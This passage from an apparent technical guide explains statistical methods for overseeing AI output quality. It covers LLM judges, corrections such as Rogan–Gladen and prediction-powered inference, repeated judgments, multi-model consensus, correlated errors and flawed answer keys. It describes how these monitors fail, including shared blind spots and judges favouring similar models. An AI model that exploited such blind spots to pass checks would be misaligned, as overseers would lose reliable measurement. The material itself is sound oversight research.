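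Judges also cost money to run. Choi and colleagues write *A* for the bracketed term in the formula divided by *J*², and *D* for *r*(1 − *r*)/*J*², where *r* is the flag rate. If a human label costs *h* and a judgment costs *c*, direct checking costs *he*(1 − *e*) divided by the target variance, and using the judge costs

(√(*hA*) + √(*cD*))²

divided by the same variance. The target precision therefore doesn't affect which method is cheaper. The judge is cheaper only if human labels cost more than a break-even price. At the AI companies' list prices on 10 October 2026, the break-even prices for the six pairs were about $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 and $21.55 per label, with the lowest for GPT-5.5 judging Llama. For the other 50 pairs, no price is high enough.

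The range is so wide because the break-even price rises steeply as the ratio approaches 1. With everything else equal, the price at a ratio of 1.05 is about 50 times the price at 1.45. A clerk who checks an answer for $0.50 would be cheaper than the judge in four of the six pairs. A specialist would cost more than the judge in all six if each label takes five minutes at $500 an hour, or about $42, as *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) assumes.

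### The correction and prediction-powered inference

Choi and colleagues' ratio applies to the Rogan–Gladen correction, but prediction-powered inference can give a different estimate from the same labels. Suppose a trusted source labels 100 random outputs and finds 12 errors. The good check flags 20 of these outputs, 10 wrong and 10 right, and flags 17% of the other outputs. The labels give a detection rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 11.4%, so the Rogan–Gladen correction gives an error rate of 7.8%. Plain prediction-powered inference subtracts the check's 8-point overcount on the labelled outputs from 17%, giving 9%. The tuned version starts from the 12% error rate in the labelled sample. The sample had 3 more flags than the 17 expected from the rate on the other outputs, so the tuned version lowers the estimate by 0.45 points for each extra flag, to 10.7%.

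How useful a judge appears depends on the correction method. Under the tuned version, the judge with a ratio of 0.25 in the example above would make each label worth about 1.2 labels, if the labels come from a random sample of the AI's own answers. The small number of pairs above 1 is therefore partly due to the correction method. By the theory in an earlier section, the tuned version can't do worse than the labels alone in large samples, although with a poor judge it won't do noticeably better.

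Chen and colleagues compared the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena. They used three pairs of chatbots, each including Claude Opus 4, and two judges whose *J* ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. In each of 1,000 random splits, they revealed 10% of the votes, about 40 to 50 per pair. The 90% intervals for the win rate averaged 76 to 96 points wide with the correction, 35 to 44 points with plain prediction-powered inference and 27 to 30 points with the tuned version. The correction's intervals always contained the true win rate, but they were useless because they covered most of the range from 0 to 100%.

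The judges apparently did nothing to narrow the tuned intervals, since by the usual formula 40 to 50 votes without any judge would give intervals about 23 to 26 points wide. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports a similar result for human ratings of AI work on occupational tasks. Adding LLM judges made the intervals 1% to 12% wider than those from human ratings alone, whether people had rated 5% of the outputs or half of them. The judges predicted the human ratings no better than a simple program based only on which words a response contained. In practice, a judge can widen the intervals partly because the overseer has to estimate the size of the adjustment from the same few labels.

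Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, uses small-sample simulations to derive a rule of thumb based on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's marks and the human ones. Under this rule, a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. With the judge's marks added, each human label is worth at most 1.67 labels when ρ² is 0.4 and at most 1.25 when it is 0.2. The good check has a ρ² of 0.31, which falls between the two limits, and the weak check has 0.04, which is below both. Arawjo's software does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels.

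An overseer who has labels for a random sample of the AI's current outputs should therefore use either the tuned version or no judge. The correction remains useful mainly for applying a judge's error rates, measured on one AI, to the next AI without new labels. Lee and colleagues show that this works as long as the judge's marks depend only on whether an answer is right.

### Reusing one model's calibration for another

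In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (May 2026), James Fiedler tested this condition on four MMLU-Pro subjects. Two small models with similar accuracy, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Two judges then read each model's reasoning, with the letter of the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The table gives each judge's *J*.

| Subject | Judge | On Gemma 3 12B | On Qwen 2.5 7B |
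|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Law | Mistral Large | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | 0.37 | 0.43 |

In every subject, both judges were better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma 3. Mistral Large shows this pattern as well as Gemma 4, so it can't be explained entirely by Gemma 4 having trouble with the reasoning of a model from its own family, though that might contribute.

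In law, Mistral Large accepted 72% of Gemma 3's answers and 70% of Qwen's, but only 33% and 31% were right. Both raw acceptance rates were 39 points too high, so by luck the measured difference between the models was almost exactly right.

Fiedler tested whether calibration carries over to a new model by treating Qwen as an existing model with labelled answers and Gemma 3 as a new model without any. He used one third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. The table shows Gemma 3's estimated accuracy minus Qwen's, in points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

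| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw marks | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Correction, with Qwen's calibration for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Correction, with separate calibrations | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

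In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but the correction with Qwen's calibration put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The raw marks also put it behind, but by less. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the correction again made the error larger, moving the estimate from −11.5 to −21.8.

The reversal comes from the false-alarm rate. In biology, Mistral Large rejected about 1% of Qwen's right answers but 25% of Gemma 3's. For every 100 answers from Gemma 3, it therefore rejected about 18 more right ones than Qwen's calibration would predict. The correction treats these extra rejections as signs of error and divides them by Qwen's *J* of 0.38, which adds almost 50 percentage points to Gemma 3's estimated error rate. It put Gemma 3's accuracy at 24%, when it was actually 77%.

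As an earlier section noted, false alarms cancel out of a comparison if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both AIs. Fiedler suggests testing this by measuring the difference between the two *J*s, with an interval. In biology the interval was well away from zero for both judges, so the overseer would have seen the problem. In maths it included zero, but the correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were practically tied, so passing the test does not guarantee an accurate comparison. The test also needs labelled answers from both models, so the overseer must do most of the labelling that reusing a calibration was meant to avoid, at least the first time.

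Sharing labels between models doesn't work for prediction-powered inference either. Fiedler proves that if the overseer uses one model's labels for another and sets the adjustment to remove the bias, the method becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction. With separate labels for each model, prediction-powered inference did best in this experiment, and it used no more labels in total than the shared correction. Its biology estimate was still off by 10 points. When *J* is close to zero, the method relies almost entirely on the labelled questions, which may by chance have been easier for Gemma 3. The experiment used only one random split of the questions, so we can't tell from it how often such errors or reversals occur.

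### Asking the same judge ten times

An overseer without labels could try to estimate a judge's error rates by having it mark each answer several times. If the judge's mistakes are independent from one marking to the next, a wrong answer that it accepts 15% of the time will usually get one or two acceptances out of ten, and a right answer that it accepts 90% of the time will get about nine. The overseer could then separate the two groups and estimate both error rates. Zhang and Martinez, in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026), tested whether mistakes are independent in this way, using seven open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

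Each model marked 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 judgments across all models. The answers came from VerifyBench and VerifyBench-Hard, where people had labelled whether each response to a reasoning question agreed with the reference answer. One prompt withheld the reference answer, so the judge had to solve the problem itself.

The judges mostly gave the same verdict when they judged an answer again. On VerifyBench, the correlation between two judgments of the same answer, calculated separately for right and wrong answers, was between 0.50 and 0.93. By the formula for the design effect, ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. More repeats would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent judgments can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation. For the least correlated judge with the standard prompt, going from ten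 judgments to twenty raises that number from 1.81 to 1.89, and it would stay below 2 however many judgments were added.

Repeating a judgment averages away the part of the error that changes from run to run, which is often small. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of AI answers about medical images, rerunning the same judge with the same instructions changed 5.5% of its marks. Repetition doesn't remove mistakes that the judge makes every time it judges a particular answer. Zhang and Martinez simulated an AI that was right 30% of the time and a judge that accepted 15% of its wrong answers and rejected 10% of its right ones. A single round of judgments overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 7 points. A majority vote over ten judgments removed this bias when the judgments were independent. When the correlation between judgments was 0.5, the bias was still 6.6 points, and at 0.9 the vote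 was no better than a single judgment.

The judge's consistency also biases methods that estimate its errors without labels. The standard model assumes independent judgments, so answers with ten acceptances or none lead to the estimate that the judge almost never errs. In all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set, the standard model underestimated the sum of the judge's two error rates, typically by 31 percentage points. None of its 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers accepted contained the true value.

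Zhang and Martinez replace it with a *beta-binomial* model, which gives each answer its own probability of acceptance and adds a parameter for how strongly repeated judgments agree. On VerifyBench, 90% of the new model's intervals for the share of wrong answers accepted contained the true value, but the intervals averaged 53 percentage points wide, about twelve times as wide as the earlier model's.

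The new model needs at least five judgments per answer, because with four, different situations can produce exactly the same data. For example, the AI might be right half the time, with a judge that accepts 15% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Or the AI might be right a quarter of the time, with a judge that accepts 38% of wrong answers, rejects 5% of right ones and repeats its earlier marks more often. Very strong correlation is a problem with any number of judgments, because if the judge always gives the same mark, the repeats add no information.

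The method's performance depends mainly on *J*. Its estimate of the AI's accuracy was off by 2.7 points on average when *J* was above 0.8, by 12 points when *J* was between 0.2 and 0.5, and by 34 points when *J* was below 0.2. On VerifyBench-Hard, all seven judges had a negative *J* when they didn't see the reference answer, meaning that they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. The sample contained only 24 right answers, so the individual values of *J* are imprecise. But a model that assumes a positive *J* will treat such a judge as a good one and mistake right answers for wrong ones and wrong answers for right ones.

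A few labels reduce error more than many repeated judgments do. In another simulation, with 500 answers, a *J* of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5, a majority vote over ten judgments had a typical error of 21.5 points. Labelling 50 random answers and ignoring the judge reduced this to 6.5. Plain prediction-powered inference with the same 50 labels had an error of 8.9, so at this *J* the judge made the estimate worse. With a *J* of 0.75, the judge helped, lowering the error from 6.8 points to 4.8. The beta-binomial model with labels lowered it further, to 3.7 points, but it had an advantage because the simulated data followed its assumptions.

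### What these experiments leave out

Multiple-choice questions are convenient because the answer key shows which answers are right, but results on them may not carry over to other work. To judge whether option C is right, a model must more or less answer the question itself, so it will often fail on the questions the other model got wrong. In some real tasks, checking the work is easier than doing it. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge of how software tools had combined conflicting changes to a program. Measured against 292 human labels, it accepted none of the roughly 111 bad results and 64.6% of the acceptable ones, which gives a *J* of 0.65. By the rule of three, its true rate of accepting bad results could still be almost 3%. On a separate sample of 20 conflicts, a variant of the judge accepted 2 of the 4 bad results.

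Open-ended text also varies in quality by degree, so people score it instead of marking it right or wrong. Unell and colleagues studied which texts people should score to estimate how well a judge agrees with human scores. Their method draws 20 random samples and picks the one in which the judge agrees with several other models about as much as it does on the full dataset. Across 15 sets of human scores and five judges, this reduced the average error in the estimated agreement by 18.7% compared with a single random sample. It beat the random sample in only 54% of individual trials, and its advantage was largest with very few labels. The method also lacks the guarantees of random sampling, and it can fail if the other models share the judge's blind spots.

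The human checkers are the least realistic part of these audits. The audits simulate them by looking up the answer key, so they never make the mistakes a real checker would. Those mistakes bias the estimate just as a judge's do, however carefully the overseer has grouped and weighted the sample. Choi and colleagues show that the same correction works for people, but only after someone has measured the checker's error rates. If the overseer calibrates a judge against a checker who makes mistakes, the resulting error rates describe how often the judge disagrees with the checker, so a judge that is right when the checker is wrong will look worse than it is.

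## Agreement between models as a check

An overseer without an answer key or a reliable human checker can still compare several models' answers. *Collective Reasoning Among LLMs* (2025) proposes this for statistics questions where a fixed answer key is inadequate, using the models' consensus in place of the true answer. How much an overseer learns from the consensus depends on whether the models make their mistakes independently.

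### What agreement reveals if errors are independent

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a customer is due a refund, and each is wrong on a share *e* of them. Both are right with probability (1 − *e*)² and both are wrong with probability *e*², so they agree at a rate of

1 − 2*e*(1 − *e*)

Two models that each err 10% of the time therefore agree on 82% of questions. An overseer who sees an agreement rate *A* can work backwards:

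*e* = (1 − √(2*A* − 1)) / 2

This estimate assumes that the models are right more often than wrong, since two models that err 90% of the time would also agree on 82% of questions. It doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. With 100 questions, its standard deviation is about 2.4 percentage points, slightly lower than with 100 perfect checks on one model, because the overseer is using 200 answers.

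An answer is also more likely to be right when both models agree on it. If each model has an error rate of 10%, only 1.2% of the agreed answers are wrong. If the overseer flags every answer from the first model that the second disagrees with, this consensus check has a detection rate of 90%, a false-alarm rate of 10% and a *J* of 0.8. It detects more errors on questions with many possible answers, because two models that are both wrong will often give different answers.

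### What shared mistakes do to the estimate

Now suppose that each model is wrong 20% of the time and that their errors have a correlation *c* of 0.5. The probability that both are wrong is *e*² + *ce*(1 − *e*), which is 12%, compared with 4% if the errors were independent. The probability that both are right rises from 64% to 72%, so the models agree on 84% of questions. An overseer who assumes independence will infer an error rate of about 9%, less than half the true rate. The overseer will also expect fewer than 1% of the agreed answers to be wrong, when 14% are.

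Asking more questions doesn't help, because the agreement rate is now 1 − 2*e*(1 − *e*)(1 − *c*), and many combinations of *e* and *c* give the same rate. Two models that are wrong half the time, with a correlation of 0.68, would also agree on 84% of questions. Correlation weakens the consensus check too. Its *J* is (1 − 2*e*)(1 − *c*), which here falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement, which cannot prove that they err rarely. If two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Their average error rate is therefore at least half their disagreement rate, however correlated their errors are. For example, two models that disagree on 16% of such questions have an average error rate of at least 8%.

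Adding more models helps less than one might hope. If *k* checks have a correlation of *c* between each pair, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

independent ones. This is the design effect from an earlier section, applied to checks instead of outputs, and *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same variance for models' votes. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent judges, and no number of judges can be worth more than 1/*c*, which is 2.

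*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) gives a formula for how often a whole panel of models makes the same mistake. The formula assumes that question difficulty follows a Beta distribution, and more variation in difficulty makes the models' errors more correlated. The table uses this formula to show the share of unanimous answers that are wrong when the questions are yes-or-no and each model is wrong 20% of the time.

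| Models on the panel | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.9% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 9 | 0.0004% | 6.4% |

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

With three or more checks, an overseer can estimate each check's error rates if the checks are *conditionally independent*. Among the wrong outputs, and likewise among the right ones, knowing one check's marks then doesn't help predict another's. Dawid and Skene developed the method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) for cases where several doctors assess the same patients and nobody knows the true diagnosis.

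An example with three models shows why agreement rates can reveal error rates. If two models' errors are independent, their agreement rate *A* and error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂ satisfy 2*A* − 1 = (1 − 2*e*₁)(1 − 2*e*₂). Suppose three models have error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The first agrees with the second on 74% of questions and with the third on 66%, while the second and third agree on 62%. The values of 2*A* − 1 are therefore 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the last gives 0.64, which is (1 − 2*e*₁)², so the first model's error rate is 10%. The same method gives the other two error rates.

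This shortcut assumes that a model is equally likely to err whether the true answer is yes or no. Dawid and Skene avoid the assumption by using the frequency of every pattern of marks. Three right-or-wrong checks can produce eight patterns, whose frequencies add up to 1, so they provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the AI's error rate, three detection rates and three false-alarm rates. Two checks are too few because they provide three numbers for five unknowns.

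Hui and Walter showed in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980) that two checks are enough if the overseer applies them to two groups of outputs with different error rates. The results then provide six numbers from which to estimate six unknowns. The electricity company could use ordinary and solar bills as the two groups, but only if each check made mistakes at the same rates on both kinds of bill, which seems doubtful.

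Correlated errors between models can make the estimated error rates badly wrong. Suppose three models are each wrong 20% of the time, the first two have an error correlation of 0.5, and the third errs independently. The three-model calculation gives error rates of about 9% for the first two and 28% for the third, which looks less accurate because it doesn't share the others' mistakes.

With three checks, the overseer has no numbers left over to test whether they are independent. Four checks provide 15 numbers for nine unknowns, so the overseer can detect some kinds of dependence. But if all the checks make the same mistakes, the method can treat their shared answer as the truth and still fit the data well. *A Bayesian Approach Towards Crowdsourcing the Truths from LLMs* extends Dawid and Skene's model to LLMs by using the probabilities they assign to their answers, but better probabilities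 don't remove mistakes the models share.

### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected if models chose wrong options at random |
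|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, and so did more accurate models. On HELM, having the same developer added about 2 percentage points to the rate of shared wrong answers, while raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation added about 5. On Hugging Face, having the same developer added about 7 points, and the accuracy increase added about 1. An overseer who replaces a weak second model with a strong one gets a more accurate check, but the new model is more likely to repeat the first model's mistakes.

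Some of this overlap is less worrying than it looks. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even models that err independently would agree more often than if they picked wrong options at random. When the answer key is wrong, two good models will also agree on an answer that is marked as an error, which would make accurate models' mistakes look more alike than they are.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) adjust for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions. Their measure, CAPA, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so it is 0 for models that agree as often as independent ones would. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from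 other developers in its band. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

Goel and colleagues also had nine LLM judges mark, without an answer key, 39 models' written answers to MMLU-Pro questions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to them, even after adjusting for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. The researchers didn't establish that similarity causes the higher scores. Doing so would require making a model less similar to its judge without changing its abilities.

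Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how these correlations affect a panel of judges. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and the first five provided 90% of that. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%), but it would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had erred independently.

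All nine judges agreed on 319 of the pairs, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent. Ambiguous sentences explain only part of this gap. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel still gave only as much information as 2.7 independent judges. Picking one judge from each family didn't help, and in each of the three most correlated pairs of judges, the two judges came from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. Dawid and Skene's method was 70.7% accurate on these pairs, slightly worse than a majority vote, and came within a percentage point of the majority vote on three other datasets.

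A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. But an overseer needs an answer key to find out which model is best, so without one a vote may still be the sensible choice.

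Liu's results are more favourable, at least in mathematics. When four models from different developers all gave the same answer, it was right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but only 76.9% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro. Wrong answers are more likely to match on a multiple-choice question, which has only a few options, than on a maths problem, where they can be almost any number. On some GPQA questions, the models all applied the same convention, such as giving a quantity in the textbook's usual unit.

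The models also rarely erred on MATH-500, so unanimous mistakes would be rare even if the models tended to make the same errors. On MMLU-Pro, their consensus was right on only 46% of the questions, which is low for recent models; GPT-5.5 alone got 80.5% in Choi and colleagues' test. Unanimous answers on MMLU-Pro might therefore be more reliable under a different set-up.

### Asking one model many times

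A simpler method, called *self-consistency*, is to ask the same model repeatedly and take its most frequent answer. Liu found that errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models from the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. By the formula above, even unlimited repeats would be equivalent to at most 1.5 independent answers, compared with 2.1 for models from different families. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a vote over 32 answers from one model was right 43% of the time, while a vote over single answers from four models was right 70% of the time. The other models in the panel might have been more accurate, but votes across distinct models still scored 12 to 17 points higher when Liu matched the models' accuracy.

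In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) proves that as the number of samples grows, a vote among a model's answers to the same question becomes almost certain to choose the answer the model is most likely to give, whether it is right or wrong. Repetition therefore helps when the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one. The right answer doesn't need a majority, since 40% is enough if two wrong answers get 30% each.

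Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time. A majority vote over 11 of its answers is right about 25% of the time, and a vote over 101 answers only 2% of the time. An overseer who takes the growing agreement as evidence will become more confident in the wrong answer. The proof assumes that the samples for each question are independent, which is reasonable for separate requests to a fixed model. Errors are still correlated across a set of questions, because the model favours the right answer on some and a wrong one on others.

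*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether voting makes models more truthful on questions whose answers a program can't check. The yes-or-no questions covered facts, common sense, expert topics and future events, and five open-weight models each answered every question 25 times. The researchers pooled the 125 votes per question and tried five voting rules, including some that gave more weight to confident answers, but no rule consistently beat a single answer.

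One of the rules, called *surprisingly popular*, picks the answer that gets more votes than the respondents predicted. Many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg also expect to be outvoted, so the right answer gets more votes than predicted. The models seldom had such a well-informed minority. On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test for experts, the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time, but on the other question sets it did no better than chance.

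Single answers to those 35 questions were right 10% to 28% of the time, depending on the model, below the 50% expected from guessing. Mouzouni's result predicts that voting can't correct a model that is wrong this often. The question sets had at most 100 questions each, so the experiment could have missed modest gains, but it rules out voting as a general substitute for checking.

The researchers also gave models 10,000 random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D for each one. Some pairs of models agreed well beyond chance (up to 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), even though the strings had no correct answers. Learning the same facts in training therefore can't be the only reason that models agree.

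### Models that read each other's answers

Models that see each other's answers can agree by copying. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), groups of small models exchanged views, and some groups reached confident agreement on false claims. The pattern of connections between models had little effect on a group's final views.

Gupta (2026), in *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, studied whether a few verified corrections can correct a group that agrees on a wrong answer. A record with two possible values has 16 copies, 14 of which start out wrong. In 116 of the 128 updates, a model reads three randomly chosen copies and writes its answer into another random position. In the other 12, the system writes the verified value there instead. These corrections come at the start, at the end or at even intervals. The table gives the average share of copies that were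 wrong at the end, first as calculated for a reader that always follows the majority of the three copies, then as measured for two models in 18 runs each.

| Timing of the 12 corrections | Majority rule (calculated) | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 29.8% | 33.7% | 51.4% |
| Spread | 69.2% | 59.7% | 42.4% |
| Late | 45.8% | 45.5% | 30.6% |

Under the majority rule, the group has a tipping point when half the copies are wrong. Early corrections can bring the wrong copies below half, after which ordinary updates tend to correct the rest. If the corrections are spread out, the wrong majority overwrites many of them before the next one arrives. If they come late, the wrong consensus lasts for most of the run, and the corrections repair some copies just before the final count.

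GPT-4.1 mini followed the majority almost perfectly, and its averages were in the same order as in the calculation. GPT-4.1 nano often wrote a different value from the majority, and its averages were in a different order. For both models, the intervals for the differences between spread-out corrections and early or late ones all included zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that timing matters for real models.

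Recovery is also less certain than the averages suggest. With early corrections, 11 of mini's 18 runs ended with every copy right and 6 with every copy wrong. In the exact calculation for the majority rule, nine corrections bring the expected number of wrong copies below half, but the group then recovers only 52% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes 23 corrections, because some go to copies that are already right and the group can drift back afterwards. Gupta points out that a system able to write the verified value to all 16 copies at once should do that instead.

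### Using disagreement to choose what to check

Agreement is still useful for deciding which outputs to check. In Liu's experiment, the four models disagreed on about 75 of the 500 problems in MATH-500. A person who checked those would have found 20 of the 22 problems the panel got wrong. Liu also tested agreement on programs, counting two as agreeing if they gave identical outputs on the same inputs. When the whole panel agreed, its programs passed 95.2% of the held-out tests, compared with 52.9% when the panel split.

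Checking only the disagreements saved less work in Kohli's experiment. To find about 250 of the panel's 280 errors, a person would have had to check all 681 pairs of sentences on which the judges disagreed. The judges were unanimous on the other 29 errors, so no rule based on agreement could have found them.

An overseer who checks only the disagreements will get a biased error rate, for the same reason as one who checks only low-confidence answers. The remedy is again to check random samples of both the agreed answers and the disagreements, and weight the results by group size. If the two models are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, an overseer who assumed independence would expect about one error in 100 agreed answers but find about 14. A modest number of checks on agreed answers is therefore enough to reveal a strong correlation.

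Grouping answers by whether the models agree does not itself make the estimate much more precise. If the overseer divides 100 labels between agreed and disputed answers in proportion to the size of each group, the estimate is about as precise as one from 112 labels on answers chosen at random. If the models' errors were independent, it would be about as precise as one from 136.

Mouzouni similarly uses labelled questions to measure how far an overseer can trust a model's most frequent answer. The estimated share of acceptable answers ranged from 66.5% for GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The method works even if the model is consistently wrong on some questions, as long as the labelled questions are representative of the new ones and the labels are right.

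## Errors in the answer keys, tests and experts that count as ground truth

Nearly every method described so far needs some correct labels, if only to measure how often a judge errs. These labels come from answer keys, software tests and experts, all of which are sometimes wrong. Errors in the labels hardly matter when an AI is often wrong, but they can outnumber the mistakes of an accurate AI.

Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, and an AI errs on 2% of the questions, independently of the key. Out of 1,000 questions, the AI gets 20 wrong, and an overseer grading with the key counts those as errors unless the AI gives the same wrong answer as the key. The overseer also counts 49 right answers as errors, because the key is wrong on those questions. If no wrong answers match, the overseer counts 69 errors, and 71% of them are mistakes in the key. The table repeats the calculation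 for other AIs.

| True error rate | Measured error rate | Share of marked errors that are the key's |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24.0% | 17% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 31% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 49% |
| 2% | 6.9% | 71% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 83% |
| 0% | 5.0% | 100% |

If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, an update that halves an AI's true error rate from 2% to 1% lowers the measured rate by only about a seventh. An AI that scores above 95% with this key must have repeated some of its wrong answers, either because it has the same misconceptions as the people who wrote the key or because it saw the key in training.

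The key acts like a check with a false-alarm rate of 5%, so the usual correction works if the overseer knows that rate very precisely. An overseer who thinks 4% of the keys are wrong would correct a measured error rate of 6.9% to 3.0%, while one who thinks 6% are wrong would correct it to 1.0%. Experts would have to review about 475 questions carefully to estimate the share of wrong keys with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. They could instead review 475 of the AI's answers directly, which would measure its error rate with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points.

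### Answer keys

The makers of a hard test can unintentionally raise its share of wrong answer keys. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-written questions, and its makers discarded any exact-match question (one with a single short answer) that a model got right. According to the reviewing instructions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), each review takes an estimated three to five minutes, and reviewers don't have to solve a question that would take more than five.

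Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions to such a test, 5% of them with wrong keys, and models can answer 80% of the questions. The models match the key on 760 of the 950 questions with right keys, so the makers drop those and keep 190. The models almost never match a wrong key, so nearly all 50 questions with wrong keys stay in. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%, and it would rise further with better models.

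Later audits found many faults. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. Some questions had more than one defensible answer. The answer to one, about metal fatigue, depended on the maximum number of load cycles chosen. The answer key used 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice.

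Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam for *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, several AI models attempted each question repeatedly, and a second group of experts made the final decisions. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. A repair could concern an ambiguous question or a faulty explanation, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answer keys.

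Eight models scored on average 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised test. They gained 30 to 40 points on items where the original question or answer was wrong. If the whole gain came from these flawed items, the items would make up very roughly a quarter of the test.

Other keys are much cleaner. The 403 candidate questions for *FinTradeBench* (2026), a set of finance questions, first passed a screen for supporting data. A reviewer then examined all of them, regardless of how models had answered them, and excluded three. Shares of faulty questions range from under 1% to well over 10%, so an overseer can't assume a typical figure for a key that nobody has audited.

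### Programs and software tests

Even with a perfect key, the program that compares the AI's answers with it can make mistakes. Zhang and Martinez report that a standard rule-based program correctly judged only 66.95% of the answers in VerifyBench. It failed mainly on answers that were algebraically equivalent to the reference but written differently. Half the answers in VerifyBench are right, so this accuracy gives a *J* of 0.34. If the program's only mistake was to reject right answers, it rejected about 66% of them and would make an AI's 10% error rate look like about 70%.

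Software tests avoid this problem by running the code, but they can still reject good work. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which an AI must fix a reported problem in open-source software without seeing the tests. OpenAI chose them in 2024 from a pool of 1,699, with three experts reviewing each one to remove faulty tests.

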